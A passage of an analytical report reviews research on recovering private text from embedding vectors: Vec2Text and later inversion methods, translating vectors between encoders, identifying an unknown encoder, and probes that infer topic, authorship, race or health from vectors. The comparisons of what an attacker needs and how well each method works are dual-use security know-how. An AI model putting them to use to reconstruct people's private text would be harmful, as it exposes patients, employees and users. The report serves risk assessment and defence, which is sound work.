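The main tests used two encoders, GTR (an open model for text search) and text-embedding-ada-002 (an older OpenAI model). The last column gives the average similarity between the reconstruction's vector and the target vector.

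| Encoder and texts | Tokens | Exact match | BLEU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, Wikipedia passages | 32 | 92.0% | 97.3 | 0.99 |
| GTR, clinical notes | up to 32 | 26.0% | 55.6 | 0.98 |
| ada-002, web passages | about 32 | 60.9% | 83.4 | 0.99 |
| ada-002, web passages | about 81 | 8.0% | 55.0 | 0.99 |

On the Wikipedia passages, the first guess was never exactly right. Repeated corrections raised the share of exact matches to 41%, and keeping several candidate texts at each round instead of one raised it to 92%. Results continued to improve with more searching, so 92% may not be the limit.

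Of these tests, the one on clinical notes is closest to the earlier example about Anna. The notes came from a database of real hospital records in which researchers had replaced patients' names with invented ones. Morris and colleagues chose notes that contained at least one name and cut them to 32 tokens. Vec2Text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, although it rebuilt only 26% of the notes exactly. Without any corrections, it recovered just 11% of full names.

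Vec2Text did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on precise medical details such as "hypoxic" or the time a treatment stopped. In one note about an infant, the reconstruction misspelt a surname but kept the detail that the infant still had a breathing tube.

### The 2025 reproduction

Seputis and colleagues repeated the experiments with the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had released. In the main setting, with GTR and 32-token Wikipedia passages, they got an exact match of 94.0%, compared with 92.0% in the original. For 81-token passages, they got 8.1%, compared with the original 8.0%.

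For 32-token passages with ada-002, the second team got only 4.8%, compared with the original 60.9%. This doesn't contradict the original result, because the two teams used different inversion models. The second team never had access to the one trained on 32-token texts, so they used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens.

They had no clear explanation for why the model did so badly. Short length can't be the whole reason, because the same model did very well on Quora questions, with a BLEU of 95, and those averaged only 16 tokens. The difference may be that the questions were complete, while the passages were cut off after 32 tokens. A model trained on longer passages would seldom have seen such a short text end in the middle of a sentence.

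The reproduction also got weaker results than the original on several collections of text that differed from the training data. BLEU fell from 23 to 9 on a biomedical collection and from 15 to 8 on a collection of news articles. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used other versions of the model. Some of the original tests also used as few as 90 texts, whereas the reproduction used 200 for each collection. The original results on unfamiliar text are therefore less certain than the main ones.

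The same team tested passwords, which often have no meaning for an encoder to capture. They took real passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three difficulty levels. An easy password might be a first name followed by two digits, and a hard one might be a long string of random letters and digits. The table shows how many passwords Vec2Text recovered in full.

| Passwords | Average tokens | ada-002 | GTR |
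|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.5 | 36% | 0% |
| Medium | 4.6 | 22% | 0% |
| Hard | 11.2 | 4% | 0% |

Seputis and colleagues suggest that the GTR inversion model failed because it had less training data. Another possible reason is that its training passages had all been cut to 32 tokens, so it may never have learned to stop after four tokens. The GTR model recovered about as many of the tokens in easy passwords as the ada-002 model did, which would fit this explanation.

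Either way, the zeros don't show that GTR's vectors protect passwords. In the ada-002 tests, each password was the entire text, so the results don't show whether someone could recover a password from the middle of an email. All the rates so far are for unaltered vectors. Adding noise or rounding the numbers lowers the rates.

### Commercial encoders in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes tested Vec2Text on two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and mistral-embed, from the French company Mistral. They included GTR for comparison. For each encoder they trained new inversion models on web passages, then tested them on 800 texts in each of five categories. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. These are the exact-match rates:

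| Category | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

GTR's 9.0% on Wikipedia is far below the 92% from 2023, but the tests differed. Elaasar and Lopes trained on general web text instead of Wikipedia, allowed a tenth as many rounds of correction, and kept only one candidate text at each round. In the 2023 experiment, the rate fell by more than half when only one candidate was kept. A more thorough search might therefore raise the rates for the OpenAI and Mistral encoders as well.

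The ranking of the encoders matches the length of their vectors, which have 1,536, 1,024 and 768 numbers. The encoders also differ in design and training, so this doesn't establish that longer vectors leak more. Testing that would require varying the vector length within a single encoder.

Elaasar and Lopes trained each inversion model only once, so another run might give different rates. The choice of test texts also adds uncertainty. With 800 texts, a rate of 24.5% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The difference between health-related and general instructions for OpenAI's encoder is much larger than that. Mistral's lead over GTR on Wikipedia (9.9% to 9.0%) could easily be chance.

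They also ran no baseline without the embedding to measure how well the inversion model could do by guessing. Guessing alone can't explain an exact match rate of 47.4%, because a model with no information about an individual text couldn't tell which of hundreds of questions to write. But a baseline would have helped show how much of the text came from the vector and how much the model filled in because the phrasing was common.

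Finally, they didn't measure how many names or numbers the method recovered. The health-related texts were requests that people might type to a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital". Because these were not patient records, the 47.4% isn't an estimate of the share of medical notes that someone could recover.

### Languages other than English

Most research on inversion uses English. *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (2024) tested inversion on English, French, German and Spanish text embedded with the multilingual-e5 encoder. For texts of 32 tokens, the best exact-match rates were 65% in Spanish, 54% in French, 47% in German and 12% in English.

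The low English rate is surprising because the collection contained the same material in all four languages, and the researchers found no explanation for it. The low rate probably doesn't mean that English is safer, since they recovered 35% of English Wikipedia passages from the same encoder.

A single inversion model trained on all four languages did nearly as well as the separate models in Spanish and French, with 57% and 50%, but worse in German and English. Someone with a stolen vector therefore wouldn't always need to know the text's language.

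The published version of *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* (Chen, Lent and Bjerva, 2024) concludes that multilingual models may be more vulnerable than models for one language, partly because defences designed for English may not work in other languages. The recovery rates are mixed. On the English Wikipedia passages, the preprint reported 82% for GTR and 35% for the multilingual encoder.

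*Against All Odds* (Chen, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 20 languages and 12 scripts. When the researchers trained a separate model for each language, Kazakh and Mongolian, both in Cyrillic script, had the highest BLEU scores, about 44. German scored 31, Chinese 18 and Japanese 9.

Low scores in this study are weak evidence that a language is safe, because they often changed with the training data. Training on Arabic and Urdu together raised the BLEU score for Urdu from 25 to 50. The correcting model produced nonsense and scored 0 when trained on Punjabi alone, but it scored 53 when Gujarati was added.

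The Japanese score may also be misleading. The texts were cut to 32 tokens, yet the scoring software counted an average of fewer than three words in each. It probably treated long strings of characters as single words, so one wrong character could make a large part of the text count as wrong.

Sometimes the reconstruction is in the wrong language. In the four-language study, a model trained on German turned the vector of an English news sentence about Donald Trump and a former FBI director into a mostly German sentence with nearly the same meaning. *ALGEN* (2025), which tested a different method, shows a French definition of an organic compound reconstructed in English as a compound composed of carbon. Exact match would count both as complete failures, even though a reader would learn most of what the original said.

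### High similarity with the wrong details

In the 2023 results above, the exact-match rate ranged from 8% to 92%, while the average similarity was always 0.98 or 0.99. High similarity therefore doesn't show that a particular name, date or number is correct. The second guess about the painter scored 0.99 even though it had the wrong birthday and town.

The same similarity score can also mean different things for different encoders. In the four-language study, the researchers trained first-guess models on Wikipedia and tested them on English text from other sources. The guesses were equally poor for GTR and multilingual-e5, with a BLEU of about 6, but the average similarity was 0.73 for GTR and 0.93 for multilingual-e5. In *Against All Odds*, even the nonsense from the failed Punjabi model had a similarity of 0.72.

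Elaasar and Lopes also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. Every category of ordinary prose scored above 87 out of 100, including the one in which GTR rebuilt only 8.1% of texts exactly. This suggests that the reconstructions were usually close to the originals in meaning. However, a sentence with the wrong patient's name could also score highly.

Someone who inverts a stolen vector can't check the result against the original text, so their main evidence is how similar the result's embedding is to the stolen vector. If the two match exactly, the text is almost certainly right, because different short texts seem to have the same embedding very rarely. If the similarity is 0.99, something is probably wrong, but the error could be in a comma or a patient's surname.

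### Unfamiliar subjects and predictable phrasing

The subject of a text affects the rate because the inversion model learns from examples which words are likely to occur together. A model trained on Wikipedia will have had many examples of sentences that give a person's birthplace and profession, but few of the shorthand nurses use. This probably explains much of the difference between Wikipedia passages and clinical notes in the 2023 results, since both tests used GTR and texts of about the same length.

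The four-language study gives a more direct comparison. With multilingual-e5 and 32-token texts, an inversion model trained on English Wikipedia passages scored a BLEU of 81 on other passages from the same collection, but only 21 on English text from other sources. A model trained on that other kind of text scored 49 on it. Both models were tested with the same encoder and the same type of text, so the first model's lower score came from its training and not from a lack of information in the vectors.

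Morris and colleagues found that Vec2Text was generally better at recovering words common in its training data. It could also recover some words it had never seen, probably by assembling them from familiar tokens. Rare names are therefore harder to recover, but recovering them is still possible.

Predictable phrasing makes exact recovery easier. Many health questions follow a standard form, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. If an inversion model can identify a question about diabetes symptoms from its vector, it can fill in most of the remaining words using the patterns of English it learned in training. A more unusual sentence requires more information from the vector, just as random words required more than text from novels.

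Elaasar and Lopes suggest repetitive phrasing as a possible reason for the high rates on health-related instructions, but they didn't test it separately. Their paraphrase test gives the idea some support. When a language model reworded each general instruction while keeping its meaning, the exact-match rate fell for all three encoders, from 24.5% to 19.8% for OpenAI's. The rewording may also have changed other things, such as the number of tokens.

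This matters for judging a leak because the words that are easy to guess are usually not the secret ones. A method could rebuild many standard questions exactly and still miss an unusual surname or a phone number. The opposite can also happen, as with the clinical notes, where Vec2Text recovered most of the names but made mistakes elsewhere.

### Longer texts

Exact match falls with length partly because a longer text offers more chances for a mistake. Suppose that each token has the same chance p of being right, whatever happens to the others. The chance of getting all n tokens right is then

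P = pⁿ

The 60.9% rate for 32-token passages with ada-002 corresponds to a p of about 98.5%. With the same p, the rate for 81-token passages would be a little under 30%, but it was 8.0%, which corresponds to a p of about 97%. By this calculation, the error rate for each token doubled, from 1.5% to 3%. This is only a guide, because mistakes in a text aren't independent and Morris and colleagues trained separate models for the two lengths.

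Individual tokens also became harder to recover, probably for two reasons. The vector had the same 1,536 numbers to describe more than twice as much text. A single wrong word may also change the vector less when the text is longer, as von Strauss found for the hardest pairs of texts in the collision experiments. That would give the correcting model a weaker signal.

Morris and colleagues saw a similar decline across collections of different lengths:

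| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 98.6% |
| Web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 86.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 72.7% |
| News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 51.5% |

The collections differ in more than length. A medical collection with the same average length as the news articles had a BLEU of 25.8, and the model had trained on text from the same source as the web passages in the table. Even for the news articles, the reconstructions shared about half their words with the originals, which may be enough to reveal what a text is about but not to quote it reliably.

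Those 128-token texts, roughly a paragraph each, were the longest in the 2023 tests. Many encoders accept thousands of tokens, and there is much less evidence about texts of that length. *ctELM* (2026), a study of embeddings of clinical trials, describes Vec2Text as accurate on short sequences. The best evidence on longer ones is still Badger's low recovery from 512-token texts, though a better method might recover more.

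The risk of exact recovery depends on how a company splits its documents before embedding them. Developers of search systems often divide a long document into passages and embed each one separately. If the passages are only a sentence or two long, the risk is higher, because researchers have recovered exact text from the vectors of similarly short passages. An attacker is much less likely to recover the exact wording of a whole report from a single vector.

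## What a reader of the vector needs to have

The researchers behind the best reconstructions knew which encoder had produced each vector and could run it as often as they liked. Premise 3 requires that someone who could realistically receive the vector can do the same, or can manage without it. Depending on the method, that person needs some of the following:

- one or more vectors
- the name of the encoder
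- the ability to query the encoder, meaning to submit text and get the vector back
- matched pairs, meaning texts together with the vectors that the encoder gave them
- computing power

These requirements overlap. Anyone who can query the encoder can make matched pairs from public text, so leaked pairs matter mainly to people who can't query it. The encoder's name is useful for identifying which encoder to query.

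### How the methods compare

Vec2Text needs the most, because it trains on a large collection of text and queries the encoder to check and correct its guesses. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also trains on a large collection of text but doesn't query the encoder while inverting a vector. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) and *ALGEN* use smaller sets of leaked text-vector pairs. ZSinvert, as surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack*, and *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) need queries but no leaked pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) needs neither queries nor pairs, but it does need many vectors.

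| Method | Queries to the encoder | Matched pairs | Training and other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, as run by Elaasar and Lopes | For training and for every correction | About 8.8 million, made by querying | Two models per encoder; 32 to 62 hours on five graphics processors |
| *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* | For training only | About 2 million | One small model per encoder |
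| *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* | None | About 8,000, leaked | A stand-in for the encoder, and a decoder |
| *ALGEN* | None, if pairs have leaked | 1 to 1,000 | One reusable decoder; three hours on one graphics processor |
| ZSinvert | For every text | None | A ready-made language model |
| Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues | About 2,180 sentences per text | None | A ready-made language model and a second encoder |
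| vec2vec, by Jha and colleagues | None | None | At least tens of thousands of vectors; usually 1 to 7 days of training |

The methods with lighter requirements have so far recovered much less of the text.

### The cost of Vec2Text

The table lists training times for current commercial encoders as well as GTR. The times are long, but a small company could manage them, as could an individual who rented the equipment.

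Someone has to do this work only once per encoder, because the resulting inversion models work on any number of that encoder's vectors and their makers can share them, as Morris and colleagues did. The effort of training therefore protects a company's vectors only until somebody publishes inversion models for the encoder it uses.

The 2026 diffusion method also needs a new model for each encoder. Once trained, that model can work offline, so a limit on queries would not stop someone who already had it. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports accuracies of 75% to 81% for this method on three recent open encoders.

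### Working from a few leaked pairs

Most papers on the less demanding methods report ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It is an F1 score from 0 to 100 that counts only the words in that series as matches. If the original is "Anna was told on Monday that she has diabetes", a reconstruction that changes only "Monday" to "Tuesday" scores 89. "Doctors told patients on the ward to eat less" shares only "told" and "on" with the original but still scores 22, so a score in the low twenties can come from a text that reveals almost nothing.

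*ALGEN* starts with a decoder for an encoder that the attacker controls. The attacker embeds the leaked texts with that encoder, so that each text has two vectors, one from the attacker's encoder and one from the unfamiliar encoder. The method uses these pairs to calculate a matrix that converts the unfamiliar encoder's vectors into the attacker's encoder's vectors as closely as possible. It can then convert further vectors from the unfamiliar encoder and pass them to the decoder. Only the matrix changes from one encoder to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to train the decoder again.

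In tests on 200 texts, the method with 1,000 pairs scored about 41 on vectors from two OpenAI encoders and 38 on vectors from GTR. It scored 7 on random vectors. Vec2Text can rebuild whole passages after training on millions of pairs, but with the same 1,000 pairs it scored at most 17 on any encoder.

The decoder scored only 54 on vectors from its own encoder, which needed no conversion. A better decoder might therefore raise the other scores too.

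Thirty pairs were enough for a score above 20. One pair gave about 10, barely above the 7 for random vectors, though *ALGEN* describes a single pair as sufficient for a partly successful attack. Scores also fell to between 15 and 22 when the texts and the decoder's training data came from different sources.

The method's reconstructions may show roughly what a document is about, but they are unreliable on specific details. With OpenAI vectors, the method scored an F1 of 34% on the names of organisations, 14% on dates and zero on times.

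*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* uses leaked pairs of texts and vectors to train a stand-in for the encoder, which then helps train a decoder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, the first paper's method scored a ROUGE-L of 22 on a question-answering collection and 13 on news articles, with vectors from an OpenAI encoder. The earlier method of Li and colleagues scored 14 and 6.

### Working from queries alone

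ZSinvert is a zero-shot method, so it needs no training on examples from the encoder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, a language model writes a rough guess and repeatedly rewrites it, while the program favours versions whose vectors are closer to the target. The same procedure works for any encoder the attacker can query. ZSinvert's best-documented results in this report come from the translation experiments below, where it recovered the gist of some emails but not their wording.

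Zero2Text also relies on a ready-made language model, but builds the text one token at a time. Embedding every possible continuation would take too many queries, so it uses a local encoder to estimate which candidates the target encoder would place closest to the vector, and sends only the most promising ones to the target encoder. It improves its estimates with each reply.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 200 web passages and 200 biomedical texts. ROUGE-L was between 25 and 26 for two current OpenAI encoders and between 17 and 23 for two open ones. With a stronger local encoder, the highest score rose to 29. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the biomedical vectors, the score fell to about 10, so the language model wasn't just producing plausible text.

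In one example, the original passage introduced BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation and heating systems. The reconstruction correctly named BACnet and described its use in building automation, but in different words. It also added a claim that the protocol was the most widely used in the industry.

Kim and colleagues report that their method, Zero2Text, beat Vec2Text and ALGEN, but they limited the other two methods to 1,000 pairs from a different kind of text. The comparison therefore shows which method works best when an attacker has little data, not whether Zero2Text would beat a fully trained Vec2Text. None of Zero2Text's scores suggests that it can reliably recover exact sentences.

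Zero2Text also requires an attacker to send many sentences to invert a large database. At 2,180 sentences per text, inverting 4,000 vectors would take about as many sentences as Elaasar and Lopes used to train Vec2Text for one encoder. Zero2Text is therefore better suited to reading a few vectors than a million copied ones.

### Translating vectors between encoders

Jha and colleagues designed vec2vec for cases where a thief has a copy of a vector database but doesn't know which encoder produced it, can't query that encoder and has none of the original texts. It translates the vectors into the form a known encoder would have produced, so the thief can then use inversion methods that work with that encoder.

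The method depends on a conjecture by Jha and colleagues that encoders trained for similar purposes converge on a shared structure, and that a program can learn to translate between them from this structure alone. Different encoders give the same sentence unrelated numbers, but they should all place texts about diabetes close together and far from texts about trains. Jha and colleagues call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after an earlier conjecture about vision models.

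They trained the translator to meet three main conditions:

- The translated vectors, taken together, should be indistinguishable from real vectors of the known encoder. A second network tries to tell them apart.
- Translating a vector into the other form and back should return nearly the original numbers.
- Texts with similar vectors before translation should still have similar vectors afterwards.

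For each pair of encoders, the experiments used a million passages per encoder, with no passage in both sets. They tested whether each translated vector was closer to the correct vector from the known encoder than to any other candidate. The results below are for encoders built on different underlying models, and the ranges are across encoder pairs.

| Texts | Candidates | Correct vector was closest |
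|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia answers and search questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

Without translation, the rate on the first collection was 0%. This is strong evidence that the encoders share a structure and that the translator learned it. Rates near 100% for encoders built on the same underlying model are much weaker evidence, because their vectors usually matched without translation.

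The drop on medical records is large, but the average similarity between translated and correct vectors does not show it. When the method translated GTR's vectors into those of the encoder E5, the average similarity was 0.82, but the correct record ranked first only 1% of the time. Many medical records resemble one another, so a translated vector can be close to the correct one and still be closer to hundreds of others.

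### What translation revealed about the documents

Jha and colleagues first tried to infer properties of the documents by comparing each translated vector with the known encoder's vectors for a list of labels. With 19 possible topics, the closest label was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets. When one encoder embedded both the tweets and the labels, so that no translation was needed, it was correct for 24% to 34%. The labelling technique therefore seems to have limited the result more than the translation did.

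For the medical records, they compared each vector with 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of the ten closest applied to the patient. When they translated vectors between encoders built on different models, the success rate was 9% to 36%. The rate for untranslated vectors, which should carry almost no usable signal in this test, was 3% to 20%, and translation improved on it in 12 of 14 encoder pairs. When they used the same encoder for records and descriptions, the rate was 76% to 100%. Translation thus preserved some medical information but lost most of what the original vectors could have revealed.

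They then ran ZSinvert on the translated vectors of 50 internal emails from Enron, a defunct energy company whose emails are public. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the best pair of encoders, it judged that 80% of the reconstructed emails did. On 50 tweets, the highest rate for any pair was 67%.

This is a much easier test than exact match, since a correct topic or first name could be enough. With only 50 emails, the 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The paper doesn't give GPT-4o's rate of yes answers for reconstructions of unrelated emails, so some successes may be coincidental.

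The examples are consistent with a partial leak. An email about an expense report awaiting approval became a sentence about an upcoming expense statement. An email to John listing trades for one day became a phrase about future transactions and a "John G". A competitor might find such fragments useful, but they aren't copies of the emails.

### What a thief would need for translation to work

Translation requires many vectors from the unknown encoder. In one experiment, a translator trained on a million of them ranked the correct vector first 92% of the time. This fell to 81% with 50,000 vectors and 1% with 10,000. A small company's document collection might not yield enough.

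Training was also unreliable. For encoders built on different models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related encoders. Jha and colleagues worked around this by training several times and keeping the best result. They could measure accuracy because they had the correct vectors. A thief wouldn't have those vectors and would need another way to tell whether a run had worked.

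The training data also made translation easier, because both sets of passages came from the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. Even in the medical test, the translator had learned from a million vectors that the supposedly unknown encoder had produced from this general text. A thief who had stolen only a hospital's database would have vectors of medical records, so the two training sets would cover different subjects. The experiments don't show how well translation would work in that case.

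### Finding out which encoder was used

An attacker who doesn't know the encoder may be able to identify it, partly from the length of its vectors. Of the 13 open encoders in *Embedding Inference Attack*, only one produces vectors of 2,560 numbers, but six produce vectors of 768.

The attack in that paper doesn't need a vector at all. It applies to search systems whose documents are public and which show users the documents they retrieve. The attacker asks the system a question, runs the same search with each candidate encoder, and compares the results using the Jaccard index:

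J = (documents in both results) / (documents in either result)

If the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3, and a candidate returns documents 2, 3 and 4, then J is 2/4, or 0.5. A score below 1 rules out the candidate, at least when the system returns the encoder's results directly.

When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions were each enough to distinguish the correct encoder from all the others. With five documents, 4,547 were. An attacker who chose questions at random usually needed only a few. The attack also worked when the system used a second model to reorder the results, and on a chatbot that searched documents using one of three encoders.

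The experiment shows only that keeping the encoder's name secret may not be much protection for systems that meet the experiment's conditions. The correct encoder has to be on the attacker's list, and the paper didn't test proprietary encoders such as OpenAI's. The experiment recovered no private text, and the attacker would still have to obtain the vectors some other way.

*Embedding Inference Attack* surveys inversion methods and concludes that they all require either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. It leaves out vec2vec, which requires neither. It also lists ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but according to its own description, ALGEN also needs the matching texts, because it has to embed them with a second encoder. With those corrections, the survey supports the conclusion that the methods that have recovered exact text have all had access to the encoder,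 while those without it have recovered mostly fragments and general meaning.

### Are the laboratory conditions realistic?

A company could reasonably object that these experiments make the attack too easy. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that inversion attacks assume access to both the vectors and the encoder. In the most successful tests, the attacker also had a lot of training text similar to the target texts, which were short.

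Elaasar and Lopes reply that access to the encoder is a realistic assumption, because anyone can pay to use a commercial one. *Embedding Inference Attack* also argues that many search systems use open encoders or public services, and that vendors publish lists of the encoders they offer. If a company uses a popular encoder for its search system, potential attackers can therefore use the same one. It is plausible that most companies rely on a few public encoders, but neither paper counts how many do.

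The reply answers the part of the objection about access to the encoder, but not the part about the text. Ready access to OpenAI's encoder won't help an attacker much if the vectors come from long reports full of specialist terms, since recovery rates for long or unfamiliar texts were low even in the laboratory.

How much the objection matters also depends on who has the vectors. A contractor who builds a recommender from a shop's vectors will often need the encoder to process new messages, and so may have everything Vec2Text requires. A hosting company has many vectors and may be able to learn the encoder's name from its customer. A thief with a few vectors from a privately trained encoder is in a much weaker position, because without queries or leaked pairs the thief would have to rely on translation, which needs far more vectors.

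Premise 3 is therefore plausible for short texts when the encoder is public and the person can train an inversion model or find a ready-made one. For a private encoder, the evidence supports only the recovery of topics and occasional details.

### Evidence from real incidents

None of these papers documents anyone outside a laboratory rebuilding private text from stolen vectors. *ALGEN* describes three hypothetical ways an attacker might obtain vectors: by overusing a service that returns them, by intercepting an AI agent's traffic with a database, or through a database that an insider has misconfigured. UpGuard found exposed Chroma databases, which shows that outsiders can sometimes reach stored vectors, but not that anyone has inverted them.

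The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that inversion is rare. An attacker can run the inversion on their own computer after copying the vectors, and any queries go to the encoder's provider, not to the company that lost the data. The company might detect the theft without learning what the thief did with the vectors. Where the database also stores the readable text, thieves have no reason to invert the vectors.

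## Reading topics and harmful meaning without rebuilding the text

Someone who can't rebuild a text from its vector may still be able to use a probe to learn the text's topic or author.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, a person collects texts for which they already know the answer, such as notes that do or don't concern health. They get the vectors of these texts from the encoder that produced the target vector. A small classifier then learns to tell the two groups of vectors apart. Here are six invented vectors of two numbers each:

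| Subject | Vector | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Health | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Health | (5, 2) | 3 |
| Health | (7, 6) | 1 |
| Other | (1, 4) | −3 |
| Other | (4, 6) | −2 |
| Other | (6, 7) | −1 |

The first number minus the second is positive for every health note and negative for every other note. Neither number is enough alone, because the two groups' ranges overlap. On a graph, the straight line where the two numbers are equal separates the health notes from the rest. A new vector of (8, 5) has a difference of 3, so the probe predicts health.

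For longer vectors, the probe computes a weighted sum:

z = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d + b

The v's are the numbers in the vector, the w's set how much each one counts, and b shifts the boundary. In the example, the weights are 1 and −1, and b is zero. Logistic regression, a standard classifier of this kind, converts z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a z of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known answers as closely as possible.

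A yes-or-no probe of this kind has 3,073 adjustable values for a vector of 3,072 numbers. Elaasar and Lopes trained two models to invert an encoder's vectors, and each model has 220 million adjustable values.

A probe can succeed where reconstruction fails because one fact takes far fewer bits to store than the wording around it. Identifying one of seven topics takes less than 3 bits. Contrastive training also helps by placing texts on related subjects close together. In a long document, the subject usually runs through many sentences, so it may still be clear from the vector even if a surname that occurs only once has been lost.

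A probe can score high even if the vectors leak nothing, because some attributes are easy to guess from how common they are. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the probe with a guess made without the vector. If 80% of the patients in a database have diabetes, always answering "diabetes" is right 80% of the time, so a probe that scores 82% gets very little from the vectors.

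### Authorship and identity

Song and Raghunathan tested whether a probe could identify who wrote a single sentence from a book. They trained the probe, a linear classifier, on 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each of 100 to 800 authors, then tested it on 250 other sentences per author. A prediction counted as correct if the right author was among the probe's top five. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time with 100 authors and 0.6% with 800.

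With embeddings from the researchers' own contrastively trained encoders, the probe was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods, including a classifier trained on the raw text of the same few sentences. The probe needed fewer examples because the encoders had already learned from 40 million sentences, not because the vectors contained more information than the text. The encoders had also been trained to give similar vectors to sentences that appeared near each other in a book, which usually have the same author. The probe may therefore have recognised a book's characters or subject as well as its author's style.

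Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to link anonymous chatbot conversations to known users. They embedded each conversation with a current Google encoder and compared it with earlier conversations from those users. The simplest version of their program attributed each conversation to the user whose earlier conversation had the closest vector. The program could also classify the author as unknown. The table shows how many known users it correctly identified in at least one conversation while wrongly matching no more than 10% of the unknown users.

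| Conversations | Known users tested | Identified from vectors | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With coding assistants | About 30 | 50–75% | At most 5% |
| With general chatbots | About 500–1,500 | Up to about 10% | At most 1% |

One correct match was enough to count a user as identified, and the coding users had about four times as many conversations on average, so the program had more chances to identify them. They may also have been easier to recognise because people often return to the same project. Pham's team had removed usernames, file paths and repository names, but the subject of the work remained. Rewriting the prompts in a uniform style made almost no difference, which suggests the program relied more on subject than on style.

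In this scenario, the attacker is the chatbot's provider, who can read the conversations anyway. But the matching used only the vectors, so a contractor with labelled vectors and no text could do the same. The encoder accepted up to 8,192 tokens, but the median conversation had only about 50 words, so the results provide little evidence about long documents.

### Health and other personal attributes

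In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used hospital notes to test whether probes could predict a patient's recorded race from vectors of longer texts, in this case prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. The vectors came from a chat model, not from an encoder built for search. The probes were trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 2,500 drawn equally from five groups, so the chance rate was 20%.

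The probes were right about 23% of the time when the vector was the last token's hidden state, while a linear probe reached about 32% when it was the average of all the hidden states. Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation, that averaging preserves clues scattered through a long text.

A race prediction that is wrong for two patients out of three reveals little about any individual. But the notes themselves may not have revealed much more, since a classifier given the human-written summaries of patients' hospital stays predicted race correctly 30% of the time. The vectors' modest score therefore doesn't show that averaging hid the information.

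Medical conditions seem easier to infer, as Jha and colleagues found when they matched medical records with disease descriptions. This is probably because clinical notes discuss the conditions directly. *LatentDx* (2026) reports that an attacker recovered the disease in 89% to 90% of cases from the raw internal states that AI agents exchanged. Those states hold far more information than one embedding, so this result is weak evidence about stored vectors.

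### Classifying harmful text from its vector

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a content filter that the Singapore government uses. The filter converts each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers with OpenAI's larger encoder, then passes only the vector to a small neural network. The network has 850,000 adjustable values and takes up 3.2 megabytes. It classifies each text as safe or unsafe overall and scores six categories of harm at two levels of severity.

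The training set had 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models, chosen because their judgements agreed best with those of six people, labelled the texts. The encoder stayed unchanged, and the small network can learn the task in under two minutes.

The main score was F1, here measuring how accurately texts were flagged rather than how accurately words were recovered. On a test in Singlish, Singapore's mix of English and other languages, the filter scored 88.1. The best competitor, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail, scored 69.6 using the text itself.

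Much of that lead came from local training data. The same design averaged an F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, compared with 45.3 when trained on public English data. In an earlier pilot, Tan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also retraining Llama Guard, Meta's text checker, for the task. It scored 89.8 on Singlish, while a network that received only vectors scored 85.8. On their own test set, the vector-based network was slightly ahead, at 82.9 to 82.1. The vectors therefore preserved most of what a text checker could use to recognise harm.

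The filter was less reliable at identifying the kind of harm. All the systems tested, including those that read text, had F1 scores between 30 and 70 for individual categories. On the Tamil version of the Singlish benchmark, the vector-based filter scored 66.6, while text checkers from Google and Meta scored about 73.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, had more success with categories. Their logistic regression probe, trained on OpenAI embeddings of Arabic prompts, assigned 86% of prompts to the correct one of seven harm-related topics. Always choosing the most common topic would have been right 27% of the time. The probe did best on adult content and worst on harm to others, a broad category that overlaps with bullying and self-harm. Its accuracy fell to 74% on a later blind test.

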